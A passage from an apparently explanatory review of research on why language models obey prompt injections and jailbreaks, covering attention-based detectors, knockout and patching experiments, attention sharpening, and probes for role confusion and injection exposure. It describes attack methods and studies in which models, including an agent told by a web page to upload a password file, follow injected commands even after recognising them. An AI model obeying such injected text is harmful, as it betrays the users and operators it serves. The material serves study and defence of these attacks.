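| B | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.46 | −0.26 | dropped |
| C | 0.05 ± 0.002 | 0.02 ± 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.032 | +0.01 | kept |

Head B's attention to the instruction falls by a quarter on average, but the clean and attacked values vary too much for the rule to keep it. With k = 1, the rule would keep it, because its score would be 0.35 − 0.34 = +0.01. Head C never gives the instruction much attention, but it qualifies because its small drop is consistent. The rule therefore counts a head as important if it reliably separates clean from attacked inputs, though such a head may have little influence on the reply.

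Hung and colleagues found these heads using just thirty random sentences written by GPT-4. They paired the sentences with an instruction to say a certain word, then made attacked versions by appending a request to ignore that instruction and say something else. They selected heads whose attention to the original instruction dropped in the attacked versions, so a drop on the same sentences is not evidence for the distraction effect. Better evidence comes from two other datasets, where the same heads in Qwen2 again had the largest differences between clean and attacked inputs, although the size of the differences varied.

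Hung and colleagues also varied k for Llama 3 8B and measured how well the selected heads' average attention identified attacked inputs in a public dataset of injections. The approximate counts in the third column are based on the model's total of 1,024 heads.

| Selection | Share of heads kept | Approximate number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
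| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

With k = 0, the rule keeps every head whose mean attention to the instruction falls under attack, however slightly. In Llama 3, 83.5% of heads met this condition on these simple sentences, so the loss of attention is widespread there. In most heads, though, the loss is too small or too irregular to distinguish attacked inputs from normal ones. Detection worked best with about three heads, and using all 1,024 lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.821. A single head did worse than three, perhaps because no other head compensates when it behaves unusually on some input.

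Across the five models, most of the important heads are in the first few layers or the middle layers. Hung and colleagues suggest that heads in these layers may have more influence on whether a model follows instructions, but they did not test this by changing those heads.

### The focus score and its two definitions

The focus score is the average of Attn(I) over the important heads H:

focus score = (1 / |H|) · sum of Attn(I) over all heads in H

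If heads A and C from the earlier example were the only important ones, a typical clean input would have a focus score of (0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325, and a typical attacked input would have one of (0.20 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.11. Almost all of the difference comes from head A, because the average weights every head equally and head C's attention is only 0.05 even on the clean input.

This is the definition in the paper, but the researchers' software normally computes something else. The code they released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, can either use the raw sum or divide it by the attention on the instruction and the data D together:

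ratio = Attn(I) / (Attn(I) + Attn(D))

The detector on Hugging Face uses the ratio by default and flags an input if the average over the important heads is 0.5 or lower. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out the discrepancy and use the ratio in their experiments.

The two versions can give different results because much of a head's attention may go to an attention sink or to chat template tokens, which belong to neither the instruction nor the data. The next table shows four invented cases for one head.

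| Case | Instruction | Data | Sink and template tokens | Raw share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weight moves from instruction to data | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weight moves from sink to data | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weight moves from instruction and data to sink | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The raw share and the ratio both fall when the head shifts attention from the instruction to the data, which is the distraction effect as Hung and colleagues describe it. If the data instead gains attention from the sink, the ratio halves even though the instruction receives as much attention as before. If the head becomes less active and sends more weight to the sink, the raw share falls by more than half, but the ratio stays the same. A drop in the ratio therefore means that the instruction receives less attention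 relative to the data, but not necessarily less attention overall.

The ratio also responds more strongly than the raw share to the length of the data, because it excludes the sink, which can make up most of the softmax total. Suppose the sink contributes 80 to that total, the instruction 10 and the data 10. The instruction's raw share is 10%, and the ratio is 0.5. If the data doubles in length and contributes 20, the raw share falls only to 9.1%, while the ratio falls to 0.33.

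Kawasaki and Lee found a separate error in the released code. For most of the models, the code added a second start token to the input, which moved every later token one place from its expected position. The code also counted the instruction and the data as one token too long. The measured spans therefore did not quite match the real ones, which could matter for an instruction of only two or three words. When they corrected the error, the focus score still separated clean from attacked inputs very well on short texts, so the error did not create the effect.

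### Longer inputs from software agents

Kawasaki and Lee also measured the focus score on inputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model calls tools to do tasks such as banking, and the injection is in a tool's output. They used no system prompt and treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. Their results are therefore about attention to the user's task, while most of Hung and colleagues' results are about attention to the system prompt.

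On short texts, Llama 3 8B had clearly higher focus scores for clean inputs than for attacked ones, but on the much longer AgentDojo inputs the scores largely overlapped. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of the heads gave the user's task a larger ratio when the tool's output contained an injection. Hung and colleagues' rule cannot select these heads, because it keeps a head only if its attention to the instruction falls.

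Kawasaki and Lee attribute the overlap to the long, structured tool outputs. The ratio's sensitivity to length may contribute, since ordinary differences in length between tool outputs could change the score as much as an injection does. The experiment used only 51 inputs from AgentDojo, and when Kawasaki and Lee repeated the analysis on random resamples of the training inputs, about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction. The labels record whether an input contained an injection, not whether the model obeyed it, so some of the overlap could come from injections that the model ignored. Even so, the overlap is a good reason not to assume that every injection lowers attention to the original task.

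### A model trained to resist injections

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, looked for the distraction effect in a version of Llama 3 8B they had fine-tuned with SecAlign. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the user's prompt over answers to instructions in the data. The researchers optimised successive versions of an injection against checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, then put each version into the finished model's input and recorded that model's attention.

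They identified important heads in the same way as Hung and colleagues and read the attention weights at the last input token. For these heads, they tracked the share of attention on the user's prompt and the share on the attacker's text. Neither share includes the system prompt, which was a separate passage. The first few versions of the injection changed the attention only a little. Over the next versions, attention moved quickly from the user's prompt to the attacker's text, and then both shares stayed roughly constant.

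The injected request was the same in every version, so the presence of an instruction in the data cannot alone explain the growing shift in attention. The shift also occurred in a model whose training was meant to prevent this kind of failure. But Yang and colleagues averaged only over attacks that eventually succeeded, so the curves don't show whether failed attacks would have shifted attention just as far. They also chose the heads for their tendency to shift, so the curves describe only those heads.

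### Cause, consequence or common cause

Yang and colleagues, much like Hung and colleagues, attribute the attacks' success to this shift in attention. In their account, the heads first attend more to the injected text, and the model then follows it because it has less information about the original task.

Attention to an injected instruction could also be a result of the model's choice to follow it, rather than a cause. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* notes that a model cannot carry out an injected instruction without using information from it. If earlier layers have already determined which instruction the model will follow, heads in later layers would attend to that instruction as a result. Attention would then predict very well whether the model follows the injected instruction, without affecting the choice. This explanation fits the important heads in the middle layers better than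 those in the first few, because information passes only upwards through the layers and an early head cannot react to a choice made in a later layer.

A third possibility is that the injected text affects attention and obedience separately. One of Hung and colleagues' checks makes this more plausible. The public dataset they used contains no original instructions, so they supplied their own, trying several with a Qwen2 model. An actual instruction to say a string of x's gave an AUROC of 0.979, the sentence "today is tuesday" gave 0.965, and a meaningless string of letters gave 0.967. The last two set no task from which an injection could distract the model, yet attention to the opening text still fell when the data contained an attack. The important heads may therefore respond to any instruction in the data, whether or not it competes with another one.

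It is unclear whether the model fails because the original instruction loses attention or because the injected text gains it. The two usually happen together because attention weights add up to 1. If the model has too little information about its own task, giving the original instruction more attention should help, but if it has too much information about the attacker's task, this should help only as far as it takes attention away from the injected text.

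The grading study offers some evidence that neither share of attention is enough to predict the outcome. Adding a warning about injections to the input brought attention to the rubric back above attention to the injected text. The study then compared three such warnings on Qwen3-4B. All three lowered attention to the injected instruction, but they differed widely in how well they protected the grading, and a warning that received more attention did not necessarily work better. *Important You should give me full credits!* suggests that how the model first interprets the injected instruction also matters, however much attention the warning receives afterwards.

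In all these comparisons, the researchers changed the text, and the attention changed with it. To find out whether the attention itself makes a difference, they would have to alter the attention weights and keep the text the same.

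## Whether the attention shift causes the failure

To test whether the loss of attention causes the failure, several research groups have changed the attention inside a model without changing the prompt. The most thorough tests used jailbreaks, in which the text that loses attention is the harmful request, not the system prompt. These tests give strong evidence that some jailbreaks depend on the attention the attacker's text receives, but the evidence that the request's loss of attention matters is much weaker.

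### Association, necessity and sufficiency

In the earlier example, a recipe page contains a hidden line asking for a joke instead of a summary. The attention shift is associated with the failure if the user's request receives less attention when the model replies with a joke than when it writes the summary. The shift is necessary for the failure if the model would have written the summary had the request kept its usual share of attention. It is sufficient if the same loss of attention would spoil the summary even without the hidden line.

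Measuring attention can only show that the shift is associated with the failure. Researchers would have to restore attention to the request in an attacked prompt to test whether the shift is necessary for the failure, and take attention away from the request in a clean prompt to test whether it is sufficient. Most experiments instead block or weaken attention to the attacker's text. This tests whether the attack needs attention to its own text, which could be true even if the loss of attention to the request made no difference.

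### Attention weights and contributions

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20, which contributes a vector of length 2. A token with a value vector of length 1 would contribute half as much even if it had all the attention. Attention sinks often have the opposite combination, a large weight and a very small value vector.

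In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the attention weight. This is an improvement, but length ignores direction, so two tokens can contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute, including experiments in which Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. A model may therefore not need a particular attention pattern to make a given prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing those with low attention sometimes caused severe failures.

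Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving much of the dispute by separating plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what will happen when someone changes the model. The distraction effect is a very plausible explanation of prompt injection, because people who stop looking at their instructions may well stop following them. Only an intervention can show whether it is also faithful.

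Interventions can also mislead, because removing one head may change nothing if another does the same job, even when that job is essential. Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that models still refused harmful requests without the heads that attend most to the system prompt, but could comply when such heads attended to the wrong text.

A small share of attention can also have a large effect. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) measured the attention from different parts of a prompt to a word naming the prompt's real topic. Only about 6% to 8% of it came from the positions just before the reply, but in a 7-billion-parameter model this share accounted for most of the causal effect.

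### Blocking attention to a jailbreak suffix

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports the main causal test. It studies jailbreak suffixes, short strings of mostly unintelligible text that an attacker adds after a harmful request. The chat template tokens come after the suffix, followed by the model's reply.

The researchers applied attention knockout, which blocks attention from one span of text to another, to about 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma 2 2B. In every layer, they set the template tokens' attention scores for the suffix to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the suffix a weight of zero, so the template tokens cannot take in anything from it directly. The words of the reply can still attend to the suffix.

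Nearly every jailbreak failed when the few template tokens just before the reply could not attend to the suffix, but blocking attention to the suffix from the reply's opening words only occasionally stopped an attack. The jailbreak therefore depends on information that reaches those template tokens.

The suffix evidently does more than get the model to begin with a word such as "Sure" and then continue by itself, which would be a simpler explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked this by supplying the start of the reply themselves. When they supplied "Sure" or meaningless tokens, the knockout still stopped nearly all the attacks. When they supplied a whole affirmative opening, the effect was weaker, but for most suffixes the knockout still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had succeeded.

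The knockout could also have worked by damaging the model generally. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested for this with a related jailbreak, where the attacker makes the model's reply begin with "Sure, here is". Preventing the early part of the reply from attending to those words raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text did not have this effect.

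Kwon then repeated the knockout on a model without safety training. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. This model had no trained refusal for the attack to suppress, so the attacker's words must have been helping produce the harmful text. An attack can therefore depend on attention to its own words without having to draw attention away from anything that would otherwise trigger a refusal.

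### Copying attention outputs into failed attacks

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether what happens at the template tokens is enough for a jailbreak to succeed. They used patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They assembled 300 pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair contained the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They ran the failed prompt and replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful prompt.

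This patch turned most of the failed attacks into successful ones, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Also patching the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly. The information the heads collect at the template tokens is therefore usually enough for this kind of jailbreak to succeed.

Kwon shows why patching needs careful controls. When Kwon replaced the vector at the start of a jailbroken reply with an average vector from harmful prompts, the model refused every time. But an average vector from harmless prompts had the same effect. Any large disturbance was enough to interrupt the harmful reply. This is less of a concern for the patching by Ben-Tov and colleagues, because their patch turned a failed attack into a harmful answer good enough to pass a grading model's check, which random damage is unlikely to do.

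But the patch doesn't isolate the loss of attention to the request, because the copied outputs combine a large contribution from the successful suffix with a small one from the request. They also carry information from the value vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the attention weights alone would be enough.

### The dominance score

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let Y be the layer's whole attention output at the last template token, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a span of text T. The score is

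dominance of T = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Unlike an attention share, the score depends on the length and direction of the weighted value vectors. The following example uses invented vectors with two entries each.

| Span | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 0.70 |
| Harmful request | (−1, 1) | −0.10 |
| Everything else | (2, 0) | 0.40 |
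| Whole output | (4, 2) | 1.00 |

The request contributes a vector of reasonable length here, but its score is negative because the vector points slightly against the total.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance on 30 harmful requests, each with several kinds of suffix. Some suffixes were optimised, some were handwritten jailbreaks that told the model to cooperate, and some were ordinary text, including random words, irrelevant facts and instructions about style. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and successful ones greatly reduced the request's contribution. All the suffixes were about 20 tokens long, so dilution cannot explain the difference.

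The researchers also tracked the scores across layers for one request. With a successful suffix, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix didn't dominate until after about layer 15. This order is compatible with the idea that the request's fading influence helps cause the failure. But a single example is weak evidence, and the order of two events doesn't establish that one causes the other.

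Suffixes that worked on a wider range of requests also tended to have higher dominance. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The same tendency appeared among only the prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not merely a result of the model complying. This also suggests that high dominance makes success more likely without guaranteeing it.

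### Weakening the largest contributions

The researchers then tested whether reducing this dominance would make a model safer. Of all the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, they took the 1% with the largest attention weights and multiplied those contributions by 0.1. Using this method doesn't require knowing where the suffix is, or whether the prompt contains one.

They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, selected so that 60% were successful attacks. They also measured ordinary performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to harmless requests with those of an older model. All the figures are percentages.

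| Model | Attack success, before → after | MMLU, before → after | AlpacaEval wins, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

Attack success fell by more than half in all three models, while ordinary performance dropped by at most about two points. General damage to the model would probably have lowered ordinary performance much more. The result supports the claim that these attacks depend on a few very large contributions to the template tokens.

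Knockout removes the suffix before the softmax, so the suffix's weight goes to the remaining text, including the request. This method instead weakens the suffix's weight after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical head that gives the suffix 60% of its attention.

| Case | Request | Suffix | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
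| Knockout of the suffix | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Suffix multiplied by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the request's weight doesn't rise, yet this kind of change stopped most attacks. This suggests that the suffix's gain matters more than the request's loss. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. The model normalises its vectors after this step, so the request still makes up a larger part of what remains, and attention in later layers can change in response.

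In all these results, a suffix reduces the influence of a harmful request. The request normally triggers the refusal, so a model that is less influenced by it may be less likely to refuse. The same mechanism might weaken a system prompt, but Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test that.

### Attention slipping and attention sharpening

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) directly measured the share of attention that a harmful request receives in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For every attention head, they divided the request's share in a jailbreak prompt by its share when the request appeared alone. A ratio of 0.3 means that the request's share in that head fell by 70%.

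The median ratio in Gemma was about 0.8 with a 60-token suffix that was not yet effective, and about 0.3 with a finished suffix of the same length. Dilution could explain the fall to 0.8, but the further fall to 0.3 must have come from the content of the suffix, because its length had not changed. Hu and colleagues call this further fall "attention slipping".

The researchers looked for the same pattern in two other kinds of jailbreak, one that surrounds the request with a misleading scenario and one that puts many examples of compliance before it. Because these attacks have no clear starting version, the researchers replaced varying amounts of the attack text, from none to all, with the letter x. As they left more of the attack intact, it succeeded more often and the request's ratio fell. The association is consistent, but the researchers changed the text as well as the attention, so it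 doesn't show which of the two made the attacks succeed.

They then changed the attention directly with a method called attention sharpening. It divides each attention score by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax:

weight of token i ∝ e^(sᵢ/T)

The researchers chose a temperature for each model that widened the gaps between attention scores, so the tokens that already had the most attention gained even more. They kept the total attention on the prompt constant. Attack success started at 1.00 because every attack prompt had succeeded before the change. The win rate is the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons that the model won.

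| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 79.50 | 78.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 79.13 | 75.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 86.83 | 84.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 87.14 | 84.41 |
| Average | 0.51 | 83.15 | 80.72 |

Sharpening stopped about half the attacks and lowered the win rate by about 2.4 points. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but further reduced the quality of ordinary answers.

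This doesn't show that restoring attention to the request stops a jailbreak, because sharpening may not restore it. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, one from the request with a score of 1 and one from the suffix with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the request receives 27% of the attention. Sharpening the attention by lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that share to 12%. Sharpening would increase the request's share only in heads where the request already had the higher score.

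Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may fail in two ways. The request may regain attention, and the model then refuses. Or the attack text may take so much attention that the model loses track of the request and cannot answer it. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Counting refusals separately from answers that miss the point would help to show which happens more often.

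The researchers also tested two existing defences that alter the words of the prompt. As each defence became stronger, fewer attacks succeeded and more attention returned to the request. But these defences may stop an attack by breaking up its text, in which case the recovery of attention would be a side effect.

### Injections that override a system prompt

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied cases in which the system prompt loses the model's attention. Their main system prompt told the model to help customers of a fictional company and to decline anything unrelated. They then sent user messages meant to make the model abandon this role.

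When a model obeyed an injection, researchers replaced its vector at the last input token with the average vector from cases where it had resisted. They tried this at different layers, and at the most effective layer the replacement made models resist in 77% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested which part of the layer was responsible. In Qwen3 4B, replacing the whole vector at layer 24 reversed 90.5% of the failures, but replacing only that layer's attention output reversed 21.4%. Replacing the attention output alone reversed even fewer at the six other layers they tested. The attention shift at the last token in any one of these layers is therefore too small to account for the failure, and most of the information had already arrived in earlier layers.

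Attention could still be responsible, because it is the only way a token can take in information from the rest of the prompt. The effect may build up over many layers, and Ben-Tov and colleagues got their strong patching result by replacing the attention outputs in every layer at once. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure attention shares, so their experiment doesn't show whether the system prompt lost any attention.

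One of their checks limits what attention at the last input token can explain. When the researchers sampled several replies, the model both obeyed and resisted the injection for some prompts, resisting 57% of the time on average. The attention weights over a prompt are the same each time the model processes it, so they could not have determined which outcome occurred and at most affected how likely each was.

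The patching results also depend on the setting. On two public collections of more varied injections, the best patch reversed only about 12% of the failures, and the effect was weaker in reasoning models and software agents. In *IterInject* (2026), blocking attention to the injected text in certain layers of a 27-billion-parameter agent reversed 32% of 28 successful injections, compared with 14% and 11% in other layers. That is a difference of only five or six injections.

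### More attention to a warning may not help more

The effectiveness of the three defensive warnings in the grading study, *Important** You should give me full credits!*, did not rise with the attention they received. This suggests that a lack of attention to trusted text is not the whole problem. The next table gives the warnings' average attention in Qwen3 4B and the attention that remained on the injected instruction.

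| Warning | Position | Attention on the warning | Attention left on the injection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.0733 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Check for adversarial content | After the answer | 0.0712 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Final rule for grading | After the answer | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

The final grading rule received the most attention, but the warning before the answer reduced attention to the injection far more. The study attributes this to the warning's position and wording. A warning before the answer can affect how the model represents the injected instruction, while one after it can only affect the reply.

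This comparison measures protection by the drop in attention to the injection, not by the grades the model gave. It is also a case study of a few prompts, and it averages attention over all heads, which can hide a strong effect in a few of them.

### Which claim each experiment supports

The experiments differ in how directly they test the three claims.

| Experiment | Text at risk of losing influence | What the result supports |
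|---|---|---|
| Dominance scores (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | Harmful request | Association between a dominant suffix and a successful attack |
| Knockout (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | Harmful request | Attention from the template tokens to the suffix is necessary |
| Patching (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | Harmful request | The attention outputs at the template tokens are usually sufficient |
| Weakening large contributions (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | Harmful request | Most of the attacks need these large contributions |
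| Attention slipping (Hu and colleagues) | Harmful request | Association between the request's lost attention and a successful attack |
| Attention sharpening (Hu and colleagues) | Harmful request | Changing attention can stop attacks, by an unknown route |
| Patching the last token (Wen and colleagues) | System prompt | The model's state late in the network is often sufficient to restore resistance |
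| Comparison of warnings (the grading study) | Grading rubric | More attention to a warning is not sufficient for better protection |

None of these studies shows that losing attention to a trusted instruction is necessary or sufficient for the model to disobey it. To test sufficiency directly, researchers could lower attention to the system prompt in a conversation without an attack, by as much as a successful injection does, and check whether the model still follows the prompt. To test necessity, they would need to restore attention to the system prompt during an attack while keeping the injection's contribution the same. Xiang's score bias partly resembles the necessity test, because it raised attention to a prompt and slowed the loss of the prompt's influence, but those prompts contained no instructions for the model to obey.

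## Role confusion and recognising an attack without resisting it

Attention weights show how much a model draws on a passage, but not which role the model assigns to the passage's author. Ye and colleagues argue that injections succeed because the model gets this role wrong, which they call role confusion. A command in a web page arrives inside tool tags, but if it reads like a user's message, the model represents it as one and carries it out.

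Role confusion is the main explanation of prompt injection that isn't based on attention. Several studies have found that models often recognise an injection and follow it anyway, although role confusion seems to imply that a model would resist an injection it recognised.

### How role probes work

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal vectors. Ye and colleagues trained one to show which role a model assigns to each token. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, placing one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. The copies contain the same words, so the probe can only tell them apart by how the tags change the model's vectors. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data because a user's message has user tags and also sounds like a user, and the probe could learn to rely on either.

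The probe takes the vector h of a single token at one layer, usually the middle one, and gives a probability for each role. The probability of the user role is the token's Userness:

Userness = P(user | h)

Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the tool and system roles. CoTness is the probability that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

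Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning's CoTness was again 85%, and its Userness was only 2%. Although the probe could only have learned the effect of tags, it was evidently responding to the style of the text, even when the tags contradicted that style.

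Ye and colleagues found much the same in 200 real conversations with four models. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. They conclude that style and tags affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect. The probe alone can't establish this, since two separate features could both push its output in the same direction. The conclusion is more convincing if the probe's output also predicts what the model does.

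### Attack success rises with Userness

The first such test used a jailbreak that added invented reasoning to a harmful request. This text imitated the clipped style of the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The jailbreak succeeded about 60% of the time across six models, even when the justification was absurd, such as the user wearing a green shirt. Rewriting the same argument in normal prose reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, it also reduced the average CoTness of the invented reasoning from 79% to 29%.

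To study prompt injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent based on gpt-oss-20b summarise a web page containing a command to find a file of passwords and upload it to an outside server. They placed the same command in 212 templates. Some labelled the text as coming from a user or a tool, some copied the message headers of other chat models, and some gave no role. The researchers measured the average Userness of the command's tokens, excluding those of the template.

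In a sample of 1,000 trials grouped by Userness, the attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, with an almost steady rise in between. The templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included each template's declared role, to check whether Userness predicted success only because it was higher in templates that claimed to come from a user. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. Among templates that declare the same role, a Userness 10 percentage points higher goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

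The 1,000 trials are less varied than they might seem. They combine one command with 212 templates and ten Wikipedia articles, and the researchers sampled the combinations with replacement. The trials also all used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In an earlier test with a similar task, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b but at most 2% against the other models.

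The evidence for role confusion has the same gap as the evidence for the distraction effect, because a template that looks like a user's message could raise both Userness and obedience without Userness causing the obedience. Obedience can't have caused the high Userness, though, since the probe measures Userness on the command, before the model starts its reply.

### Position and the system prompt

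Role confusion may also explain why system prompts lose priority. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its correct tags, at token 100. The system prompt's Systemness was about 5%. Untagged text at the start of the input came close to 100%, and Systemness fell almost steadily from there. The model seems to treat text as a system prompt mainly because it comes first.

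Systemness also fell quickly when the system prompt was in its normal place at the start. This could explain why the later parts of a long system prompt have less influence. Dilution doesn't explain the result at token 100 very well, because the system tags were right beside the text they marked and the context was still short.

The researchers then tested whether the probe could predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow when the system prompt and the user's message conflicted. Over 160 prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74. Token count, a crude stand-in for dilution, gave 0.59. But they didn't include attention share in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that role predicts these failures better than attention does.

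### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, distinguished exposure to an injection from a successful attack. A model is exposed when an injection appears in the latest tool result, and the attack succeeds only if the model acts on it. The researchers used agents on AgentDojo to train linear probes that detect exposure from the model's hidden-state vector just before each reply.

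The researchers tested eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of which are far bigger than most models in attention research. The probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from their training data. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to choose the best layer in each model.

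A strong exposure signal did not mean a model resisted attacks. The probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.976, yet the model carried out 24.1% of the injections that reached it. GLM-5.2 had a slightly weaker signal, at 0.949, but carried out only 0.4%. When the researchers used another language model to rewrite injections until they worked on Qwen3-8B, the probe still detected them almost perfectly.

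Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B received an injection and the probe flagged it, to find out what happens between detection and action. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the turns into three groups based on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next action.

| Response to the injection | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but did not defend against it effectively | 298 | 47.0% |
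| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The model therefore recognised the risk in 438 turns, but took no effective defensive action in about two-thirds of them. Some of these attacks may have failed anyway, because the first group includes turns in which the model only prepared to carry out the injected task, and GPT-5.4 judged each turn without seeing how the run ended. The turns also come from the settings in which injections worked best, so the proportions would probably differ in ordinary use.

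Dong and colleagues also tried to make the model act on what it had detected. When the exposure probe's score passed a threshold, they began the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections, and did the same for the next three turns. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B.

The protection came more from the added reasoning than from the probe. Adding the passage on every turn gave almost the same attack success rate in Qwen3-8B, 3.6%, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. With the probe controlling when the passage was added, the model completed 69.1%. The model could evidently resist most of these attacks if it began by reasoning about them in the right way. The experiment doesn't show why it often failed to do so on its own.

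The researchers tested which statements best matched the probe's score by inserting questions about each one at the start of the model's reasoning and measuring which answer the model favoured. In the three models that obeyed the fewest injections, the best-matching statements were about whether injected text was influencing the model's own next step. In Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained an instruction about how to respond. A model may benefit more from representing how an injection affects its plan than from representing only that the injection is present, but a comparison of eight models is weak evidence for this.

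### One set of attention measurements, two different questions

A defence that rejects every injected input also rejects those the model would have handled correctly. Suppose a model is asked to summarise 100 emails that contain injections, and it would obey the injections in 20 of them. Blocking all 100 prevents the 20 failures but also stops the model from summarising the other 80. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that blocks an input only if it appears to contain an injection and the model appears likely to obey it.

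The defence measures how every attention head in the model divides its attention between the instruction and the data at the last input token. It uses almost the same ratio as Hung and colleagues' software. Qin and colleagues trained one probe on these ratios to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that, across six models, the probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score was less accurate at predicting which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the probe trained to predict obedience averaged 0.953. Both probes use the same attention ratios, so the difference must come from what the researchers trained each one to predict. Attention at the last token contains information about both the presence of an attack and its likely success, but in different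 combinations of heads.

### Five signals on the same attacks

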